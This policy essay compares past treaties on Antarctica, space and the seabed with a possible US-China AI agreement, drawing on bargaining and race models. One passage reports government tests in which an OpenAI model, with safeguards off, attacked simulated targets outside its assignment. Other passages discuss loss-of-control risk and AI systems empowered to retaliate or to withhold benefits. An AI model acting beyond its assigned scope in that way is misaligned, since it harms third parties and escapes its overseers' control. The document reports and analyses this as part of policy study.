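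Low present value and the absence of organised interests could explain almost everything about this agreement. Ice covered most of the area until recently, and no fleet depended on fishing there. The commitment lasts 16 years and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. A party can also leave on six months' notice, so the agreement gives little insurance against another country getting all the fish.

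The signatories also had a recent example of what could happen without rules. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries fished for pollock in international waters in the middle of the Bering Sea. They caught well over a million tonnes in 1989, but by 1992 almost nothing was left. Governments stopped the fishing only after the stock had collapsed, and the stock has still not recovered enough for fishing to resume. The United States and Russia, which border that sea, were among the five coastal states that first called for restraint in the central Arctic. The Bering Sea collapse gave governments a reason to want the Arctic agreement, and they gave up little by signing it because the stakes were low.

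The High Seas Treaty, which governments adopted in June 2023 and which came into force on 17 January 2026, fits the pattern less neatly. Part of it covers marine genetic resources, meaning genetic material from organisms such as deep-sea bacteria. Companies might use this material to make drugs or industrial enzymes. Few products have come from the high seas so far, and nobody knows whether any will be worth billions.

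Governments had a much better idea of who would profit. By 2018 one German company, BASF, had registered nearly half of all marine genetic sequences in patents, and applicants in ten countries accounted for 98 percent of them. Those figures include species from coastal waters, but they show which countries had the laboratories. Developing countries wanted to treat the resources as the common heritage of mankind, while several richer ones wanted to keep the freedom of the high seas. Discussions at the United Nations lasted almost twenty years, so uncertainty about the total profit did not make agreement quick.

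The final text lists both principles and postpones the hardest decision. Each year, developed countries that join will pay into a fund half as much as they contribute to the treaty's budget, in addition to that contribution and regardless of what their companies earn. The parties can later replace this with other payments, such as a percentage of sales, and a country that dislikes the new terms can delay them for up to four years. The rules on genetic resources exempt military activities and most fishing.

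These terms limit what any government can lose in the near future. The United States signed the treaty in 2023 but had not ratified it when it came into force, so its companies were not yet contributing even indirectly. If a product from the high seas becomes very profitable, the parties will have to negotiate over a percentage of sales when they already know who is profiting.

### Counting the cases

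The table below compares these cases with the three original regimes. Stakes count as large if what the agreement would limit or share was already valuable, or if governments expected it to become valuable soon. Shares count as known if the main parties could tell roughly how they would fare. Large regimes are split into separate entries where states bargained over different things.

| | Shares largely unknown | Shares largely known |
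|---|---|---|
| **Small stakes** | *Agreement:* Antarctica, 1959 (no known deposits worth mining); claims to the Moon, 1967 (no use for the land, and either superpower might land first); environmental weapons, 1977, and blinding lasers, 1995 (doubtful military value); Antarctic mining ban, 1991 (no proven deposits); Arctic fishing, 2018 (no fishery yet). *Failure:* Antarctica, 1948 (minerals as unknown as in 1959); Antarctic mining rules, 1988 (no proven deposits) | *Agreement:* Svalbard, 1920 (a few coal mines with known owners); nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967, and on the seabed, 1971 (little military value, and only a few states able to deploy them); polar bears, 1973 (little hunting left to give up); marine genetic resources, 2023 (little income yet, but a few countries far ahead). *Failure:* Moon Agreement, 1979 (distant income, but two countries far ahead) |
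| **Large stakes** | No clear case | *Agreement:* fur seals, 1911 (an active industry); Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 (nuclear states named by date); economic zones, 1982 (known fish and oil near known coasts); ozone layer, 1987 (identifiable producers). *Partial:* seabed mining, 1970–82 (great wealth expected, and likely miners known). *Failure:* Baruch Plan, 1946 (one country with the bomb); Arctic haze (expensive cuts, with polluters known); deforestation, from 1990 (valuable timber and land in known countries) |

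States reached agreement in 11 of the 14 cases with small stakes and in four of the eight with large ones, or five if we count seabed mining. This is what the weaker version of premise 3 predicts. But these cases are not a random sample, several influenced one another, and failures over small stakes are easy to miss because governments may never begin talks. Eight more such failures would lower the success rate for small stakes to half.

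Whether states knew their shares seems to have mattered less. When stakes were small, states agreed in six of the eight cases where shares were unknown and in five of the six where they were known. There are few cases, and the classification of some is debatable, but there is no sign that ignorance about who would gain made agreement easier. Low present value fits these cases better than uncertainty about shares does.

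The empty cell, where stakes are large and shares are unknown, matters because the pooling model predicts the greatest gains from an early deal there. The closest case is the Baruch Plan, which failed, since nobody knew at the time how long the American nuclear lead would last. If the leading states in AI are unsure who will win, their talks would be among the first tests of whether uncertainty about shares can produce agreement when the stakes are large.

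## How large, visible and concentrated are the stakes in AI?

Premise 4 is that the stakes in AI are large, visible to governments, and held by a few leaders. Their size is the easiest of these to check, because much of the money appears in company accounts.

### What companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which run the largest American data centres, plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that total from the companies' own October forecasts. Some of the money has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But most of the four companies' combined capital spending in the third quarter went to chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. The planned total is a little over 2 percent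 of American GDP, compared with about 0.7 percent for NASA's budget in 1966.

Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data-centre products accounted for $107.6 billion of it. The biggest cloud operators bought $60.1 billion of those products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Adding Nvidia's revenue to the cloud companies' spending would therefore count much of the same money twice.

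The companies that develop the leading models earn much less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in about $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its finances because it was selling shares to the public, and American law makes it liable for misleading investors when it does so, but auditors do not normally certify figures for part of a year. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is still private, had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which adds that the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

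Both companies also quote an annual run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic's rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to company figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that its run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. It was about the same at the end of November, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. That may have been a forecast, because a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the run rate at $50 billion in October and OpenAI's year-end projection at $70 billion.

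### How much of the value is still only expected

Anthropic's prospectus in effect described a $40 trillion opportunity, based on an estimate of the value of all the work the world's knowledge workers did in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Anthropic's October run rate was about 0.2 percent of that amount. The company also cited a research firm's estimate that AI would add a cumulative $22.5 trillion to the world economy through 2031, and said this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A company selling shares has a reason to prefer large estimates.

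Businesses that buy AI have reported less benefit so far. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating earnings was unchanged at 37 percent. Accounts can miss some benefits, such as savings that competition forces firms to pass on to customers. Even so, if AI had already transformed business, surely more than 37 percent of respondents would report an effect on earnings.

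Some of the sellers are also losing money. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The OpenAI figure comes from press reports and the Anthropic figure from the company. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in during the quarter, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. Suppliers are paying for part of the boom too. AMD, Broadcom, Google and others planned to invest $26 billion in Anthropic, which buys computing power from several of them.

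Investors disagree about what AI companies are worth. The Paypers reported that prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but that some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell in November. The company ended its first day of trading, 19 November, at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

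AI therefore resembles the seabed of the 1970s in that forecasts run far ahead of results. But nobody had sold nodules commercially, whereas customers now pay Anthropic and OpenAI at a combined rate of roughly $130 billion a year. A government that gave up AI would lose a large income immediately, even if the forecasts turned out as badly as Mero's did. If the market crashed, limits might be easier to accept for a while, as the revised seabed rules may have been after metal prices fell.

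### What governments can see of the military value

In 1958 Dulles and Admiral Burke could only guess whether anybody would ever want a military base in Antarctica, but governments today can test what an AI model does. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed a cyberattack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Officials could see such a model as valuable to an intelligence agency, but they could also see a reason to want limits, because nobody had asked it to attack those targets.

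Developers also make declarations about how dangerous their models are. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of cyber risk. Anthropic was more cautious about chemical and biological weapons. It wrote in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons of these kinds. The companies choose these thresholds themselves, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable can also advertise it.

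Export controls are better evidence of what a government believes, because they reduce its own companies' sales. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, mainly on military grounds. Nvidia assumes no revenue from China for data-centre computing in its latest forecast, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The controls are incomplete, since Chinese companies can still use advanced chips remotely, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful older chip if the government received a quarter of the proceeds, so Washington was willing to trade at least part of its lead for money.

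The controls show that the United States wants to stay ahead in AI as well as profit from it. In the Tübingen team's study of Cold War conflicts, agreement was harder when each side wanted to have more than its rival. A treaty that made both countries richer might still not appeal to Washington if it narrowed the American lead.

Defence contracts are small by comparison. In July 2025 the American defence department had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which together came to about a tenth of one percent of its annual budget. In February 2026 the department broke publicly with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This dispute is better evidence of AI's value to the department than its spending is, because officials probably would not have picked a fight over a tool they thought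 useless.

Governments can therefore see that AI is useful for hacking and intelligence work, but not whether it will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

### Who holds the computing power, the models and the money

The United States leads on most measures, with China second. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that about 75 percent of the computing power in its database of large AI clusters was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The database covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and Chinese companies may disclose less, so these shares are rough.

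Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. It put private investment in AI that year at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, but these figures exclude most Chinese state spending. American and Chinese models are closer in quality than the investment figures might suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its best model, which anyone can download.

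Supply is more concentrated than use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore matter to a treaty on computing power even though neither develops leading models.

Control within companies is concentrated too. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. The company's charter also requires it to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' returns. The founders could in principle accept a limit that most shareholders disliked.

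### Who would resist limits

AI already has the organised interests that Antarctic mining lacked. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing power, with roughly half due by the end of 2030. OpenAI has commitments of around $750 billion by the end of the decade, Hindustan Times reports, and Nvidia owes its suppliers $390 billion. A treaty that slowed AI development could leave these companies paying for capacity they couldn't use.

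Many voters also have an indirect stake in AI through their pensions. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were together worth about $12.5 trillion in November, based on figures from ABC News, and pension funds own shares in all three. A limit that cut the value of AI companies would therefore affect even people who have never used a chatbot.

The companies' lobbying budgets are modest but growing. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying the American federal government in 2025, up from less than $2 million for OpenAI and less than $1 million for Anthropic in 2024. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI by American states, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from investors and technology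 executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

AI companies disagree about limits on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day its shares began trading that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. The blogger thezvi is more sceptical in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company in that position has reason to oppose limits on itself alone but support limits on everyone, as DuPont did with CFCs once it expected to sell the substitutes.

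President Trump has publicly refused limits on AI. In September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and CBS News quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He signed an accord with six technology companies that month, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Neither Eisenhower nor Johnson had taken such a position against the treaties they later proposed.

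### AI beside the three domains

The table compares AI in late 2026 with each domain when governments reached agreement on it.

| | Antarctica, 1959 | Outer space, 1967 | Deep seabed, 1970–82 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current income** | None from minerals; some from whaling, which the treaty left alone | A little from communications satellites, which the treaty allowed | None from nodules | About $130 billion a year for two developers |
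| **Current spending** | Research stations and expeditions | About 4.4 percent of the US federal budget for NASA alone at its peak in 1966 | Tens of millions of dollars by each of three mining groups | $720–740 billion a year by four companies |
| **Expected income** | Unknown, and American officials doubted that mining would pay | Unknown for the Moon | Billions of dollars a year, according to Pardo | Trillions of dollars, according to the industry |
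| **Military value** | Slight, with some fear of future bases | High for reconnaissance and missiles, doubtful for bombs in orbit | High for submarines and listening devices, doubtful for fixed missiles | High for cyber operations, uncertain beyond them |
| **Leaders** | Seven claimants and two superpowers | Two superpowers | A handful of industrial countries | The United States, then China, and a few companies in each |
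| **Organised interests** | None in mining | Armed services and aerospace companies | Mining groups, and countries that mined the same metals on land | Developers, cloud and chip companies, their investors and the armed services |

The contrast in premise 4 is strongest in the first two rows and weakest on concentration, because space in 1967 was at least as concentrated as AI is now. The United States and the Soviet Union had made every crewed flight, and France was the only other country to have launched a satellite on its own rocket. Having only two leaders may even have helped, because they could settle the important points in private. A government that thinks AI has too few leaders for a treaty would have to explain why two were enough in 1967.

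Ownership of the technology has changed more. The American and Soviet governments paid for nearly everything launched into space in the 1960s, so by banning nuclear weapons in orbit they were limiting their own programmes. Today private companies own most of the leading American AI models and data centres. A president who wanted an AI treaty would have to impose it on firms that can lobby the Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

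The military row also needs qualifying, because the value of space was already plain in 1967. Governments agreed anyway by leaving reconnaissance satellites and missiles out of the treaty. Premise 4 compares AI as a whole with only the parts of space that the superpowers gave up, and AI as a whole will always look more valuable. It would be fairer to compare those parts with what a particular limit on AI would take away. Banning a use of AI that no company sells and no army relies on would take away about as little as banning bombs in orbit did.

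Limits on more advanced systems would cost more, even though those systems do not exist yet. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The L5 Society fought the Moon Agreement to protect an industry that its members hoped for but that did not yet exist. Anthropic has similar hopes, but it already has revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

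## Is enough still unknown about AI for an early bargain?

Company accounts show who is making money from AI in 2026, but not which country would gain most if AI became far more powerful. A critic of premise 4 can accept the spending and revenue figures and still argue that the final shares are unknown. If the critic is right, AI belongs in the empty cell of the table of treaties, the one for large stakes and unknown shares.

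### How secure is the lead?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since passed to a new model 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. Companies probably keep the lead for longer than individual models do, because some models overtook others from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 followed its own o1-mini in Epoch AI's list.

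Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. So although OpenAI and Anthropic each have good reason to doubt that they will stay ahead of the other, the American government has less reason to doubt that some American company will lead.

Estimates of the current gap depend heavily on the method. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. But by late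 November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. That is a shortfall of 28 percent, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method.

Estimates in months agree more closely. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers.

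ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models as they appeared, which suggests that overtaking would be harder than catching up. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, but Chinese companies have come close to American ones with far less. None of these figures is the probability that either country would win a race. Even odds seem hard to defend, but it seems just as hard to say whether the American chance is 60 percent or 95.

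Uncertainty about when the decisive advance in AI will come adds to uncertainty about who will reach it first. A seven-month lead matters less if the advance comes in 2060 than if it comes next year, because a country that is behind has more time to catch up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a survey published in 2022 in which experts on average gave a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass people at all job tasks by 2060. The survey predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to what experts expect now, but a forecast of that kind leaves room for an advance within a few years or after several decades.

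### Forethought's deal between two great powers

Forethought's main example is set just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both countries know this and agree on the odds.

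Forethought sets the utility of r units at log₁₀(r), so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's utility is 4 and the loser's is 0. If the United States has a probability p of winning, its expected utility without a deal is 4p, and China's is 4(1 − p). Turning these back into resources gives the least that each would accept for certain:

United States: 10^(4p) units. China: 10^(4(1 − p)) units.

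At even odds, each would accept anything above 100 units, since 10² = 100. An even split gives each of them 5,000. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both have received their minimum:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Even split acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
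| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

The United States accepts an even split until its chance of winning passes about 92.5 percent. The limit was 58 percent in the earlier pooling example, where the loser had a quarter of what the winner had. Here the loser has almost nothing, so insurance against losing is worth much more.

As in the pooling example, the surplus shrinks on average as the two sides wait. If they share the same information and use it well, today's estimate of p is the average of the estimates they might hold next year. Suppose p is 90 percent and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 99 or 81 percent. The surplus would become 879 or 8,256 units, an average of about 4,568, compared with 6,016 now. The surplus falls more when news makes the outcome more certain than it rises when equally large news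 makes the outcome less certain.

The leader can still have a reason to wait. If the two sides always divide the surplus equally, the United States would get 6,989 units by signing today. By waiting, it would get either 9,560 or 5,866, a gamble it values at about 7,488. But China values waiting at only about 1,349 units, so it can offer the United States more to sign now. A deal today that gives the United States 8,000 units and China 2,000 is worth more to each than waiting. This is Forethought's answer to the objection that a leader will always hold out, and it means an early deal need not be equal.

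### Changing the assumptions

The deal, like the pooling example, depends on risk aversion. If both governments were risk-neutral, valuing every unit equally, a 70 percent chance of winning would be worth about 7,000 units to the United States, and China's 30 percent chance would be worth about 3,000. Those are the smallest shares each would accept, and together they use up the whole prize. The same is true for every other value of p.

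Assuming milder risk aversion also changes the results considerably. With the square-root function from the pooling example, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900 units instead of 9,800, and at 90 percent it is about 1,763 instead of 6,016. The United States would then refuse an even split once its chance passed 70 percent. Nobody knows which function, if any, describes a government's attitude to risk.

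The loser might also keep more than Forethought assumes, since both countries have nuclear weapons and it would be hard to take everything from either. If the loser kept 1,000 units, the surplus at even odds would fall from 98 percent of the total to about 43 percent. It is also uncertain that either country will win outright. Suppose there is only a 20 percent chance of that, with even odds between the two countries, and that otherwise each ends up with 5,000 units. Each side would value that gamble at about 2,287 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 would still be better. These changes weaken the case for a deal, but a case remains.

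Disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. If each government puts its own chance of winning above about 92.5 percent, each demands more than 5,000 units, so no split of 10,000 satisfies both. If the United States is 95 percent confident of winning, a deal is possible only if China is no more than about 89 percent confident. Such extreme confidence on both sides seems unlikely while even China Daily's favourable estimate has China slightly behind. But these thresholds depend on the logarithmic function. With the square-root function, two governments that were each 75 percent confident would have no deal, and leaders often enter contests with that much confidence.

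Governments may also know things about their own laboratories that their rivals don't. Suppose that China can make one final offer, and that the true American chance is equally likely to be 50 or 95 percent, but only Washington knows which. China can offer just over 100 units, which a weak United States would accept and a strong one would refuse, or about 6,310, which either would accept. With logarithmic utility, China makes the higher offer, because being left with 1 unit would be so bad. With the square-root function, an offer that either would accept would have to be about 9,034 units. China then does better with a low offer that only a weak United States accepts, so the talks have a 50 percent chance of failing. Private information therefore makes China give up much of its share in the first case and may prevent a deal in the second.

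A state that knows it is far behind is keen to sign but has little to offer. At p = 99 percent, China would accept slightly more than 1 unit, and the United States would make concessions only to remove a 1 percent risk of losing. Washington may also be able to do without China's signature. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow its own companies without losing the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. If that is right, an agreement with Beijing would add less to American security than people who fear a Chinese breakthrough suppose.

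### Keeping the deal once the winner is clear

Under an even split, each side holds 5,000 units. A country that finds it can take everything could double its holding by breaking the agreement, but with logarithmic utility this would raise its utility only from 3.7 to 4. If failure would leave it with 1 unit, it should try only if its chance of success is above 92.5 percent, the same threshold as at the signing. Enforcement therefore has to stop either side from becoming that confident of success.

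Under one method Forethought considers, both countries would grow in step, and each would respond to the other's small violations before they became large. This works if they can observe each other's capabilities, no single step is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Cold War limits on nuclear missiles similarly relied on observation, through satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that neither country could attack without fear of retaliation. But Forethought accepts that a country might secretly develop the key technologies for a breakaway.

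AI companies already commonly keep their progress secret, using their newest models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two rivals that agree to pace their research when each can see the other's progress only after a delay. It finds that a longer delay makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because the one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

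AI might provide new ways to enforce an agreement. Each government could empower an AI system to retaliate automatically, or to damage that government's own systems if it broke the agreement. The other side would then need to inspect the system to confirm that it would do this. Forethought also discusses a joint military force controlled by AI, and joint development of the most advanced models. It compares gradually merging functions to how European countries combined their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies. In the past, an enforcer strong enough to restrain great powers would have been the most valuable thing for either of them to capture. Forethought thinks an AI-controlled force could be less vulnerable to capture if both sides built it and could check its motives.

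Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". I am less hopeful about the timing, because the deal has to be made before the odds become clear, and the means of making it binding may not exist until afterwards.

Governments that sign early would be relying on methods that nobody has tested.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public norm that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. This additional deterrent would need no new machinery. A future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would learn of the norm in training and might withhold the benefits from a government that had cheated to build it. A government could avoid this by building an AI that simply obeyed its orders. Manheim replies that an AI with no regard for promises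 would be dangerous to its owners too, but that danger might not deter a government already willing to cheat.

### The case against deciding early

An early deal's strength is that nobody knows how it will turn out, but the parties may also not understand what they are giving up. Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money without making a mistake. But someone who sells a future fortune because they can't imagine a use for it may have reasoned badly from the start. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

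Leaders who divide future resources might make similar mistakes on behalf of whole populations, and their successors might be unable to correct them. The leaders might also write moral errors into the terms. Forethought proposes safeguards for private deals, including a way to cancel those that were clearly unwise when made, and a cap on how much anyone can promise, perhaps 10 percent of their eventual claim. For states, it suggests limiting the first agreement to resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. A right to cancel is risky between great powers, because a country that found itself winning could claim it had misjudged the terms.

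A cap looks more promising. Suppose the winner owes the loser only 1,000 of its 10,000 units. At even odds, each side values this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, and values no deal as much as a guaranteed 100. The United States would accept the deal until its chance of winning reached about 98.5 percent, and the winner would have much less to gain by refusing to pay than without the cap. With logarithmic utility, then, a modest deal provides a good part of the insurance and leaves nine-tenths of the winner's units uncommitted.

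Countries outside the deal can also object that the model divides everything between two governments. They might still prefer two dominant powers to one, because they could play the two against each other. Forethought also argues that two systems would allow comparison and competition and avoid staking the whole future on one set of values.

### What race models say about information

Forethought's model is about dividing a prize. Another group of models is about how carefully rivals behave while competing for it, and whether knowing more about one another makes them more careful.

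Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster 0 to everybody. Each team values a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

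The results below come from putting two teams into their formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% chance of disaster | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Both races are safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. A team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. When teams know only their own strength, the weak ones take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams know everyone's strength, the danger comes from close races, because the leader has to cut corners to stay ahead of a rival just behind it. The second row shows that full knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge.

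The assumption that the highest score always wins is strong, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. These states also trade safety for performance, but better performance only raises their chance of winning, by an amount that depends on the race's "decisiveness". With a performance lead of 0.5, for example, a state wins 73 percent of the time if decisiveness is 2 and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 10.

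More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small advantage is then worth a large risk. Again, a race in which no side knows any capabilities, even its own, is at least as safe as one in which each side knows only its own. But making all capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Below that level, public knowledge is safer because both sides can relax if they learn that one is far ahead, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that the race is close.

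Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with past races. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the United States, wrongly believing itself far behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the race was close, which led Eisenhower to give new priority to an American satellite programme he had been content to leave behind schedule. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

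Researchers disagree about what a state does when it knows it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a distant laggard to develop carefully or give up, as most countries without nuclear weapons did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race, found that falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. Participants in an experiment may not behave as governments do, though a government that has fallen behind may feel the same pressure.

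American and Chinese models are close enough for the more dangerous effect to apply, and public tests show everyone how close they are. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, treated a lead of six to nine months as a reason to hurry, saying that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Inspectors who verify an agreement also reveal how close the race is, so if the agreement then collapses, the rivals could end up in a more dangerous race than before.

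### A disaster that both sides would share

The race models do not include a treaty, but they show what one could achieve. In a race where both states know that one is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2. If both promised full safety, the same state would win, but the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5, so both would gain even though they already know who will win.

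The promise would still need enforcing. If the leader kept to full safety, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, raising its expected payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.8. But unlike Forethought's deal, this bargain does not depend on uncertainty about shares.

Adding loss of control to Forethought's model has a similar effect. Suppose a race carries a 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI, leaving both countries with 1 unit, and that an agreement removes this danger. At p = 99 percent, the surplus rises from 879 units to about 8,527. Even if the United States were certain to win the race, it would prefer an even split if the danger exceeded about 7.5 percent. Risk-neutral governments would also have about 2,000 units to share at any p.

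*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally, without these numbers, that racing may not serve a country's own interests once the risk of catastrophe is included, because it leaves less time for caution and encourages the rival to race too. People who favour racing often see a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

However, both governments have to believe in the danger and think an agreement would reduce it. If they put the chance of losing control at 1 percent instead of 20, the surplus at p = 99 percent is only about 1,674 units. Nobody knows what level of capability would cause a disaster, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when students did not know the threshold for disaster.

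A government that sees defeat as no better than disaster also has little reason to hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some governments might risk everyone's death rather than lose. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most tasks. If many projects could each cause a disaster, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore remove only part of the danger unless it also restrained projects in other countries.

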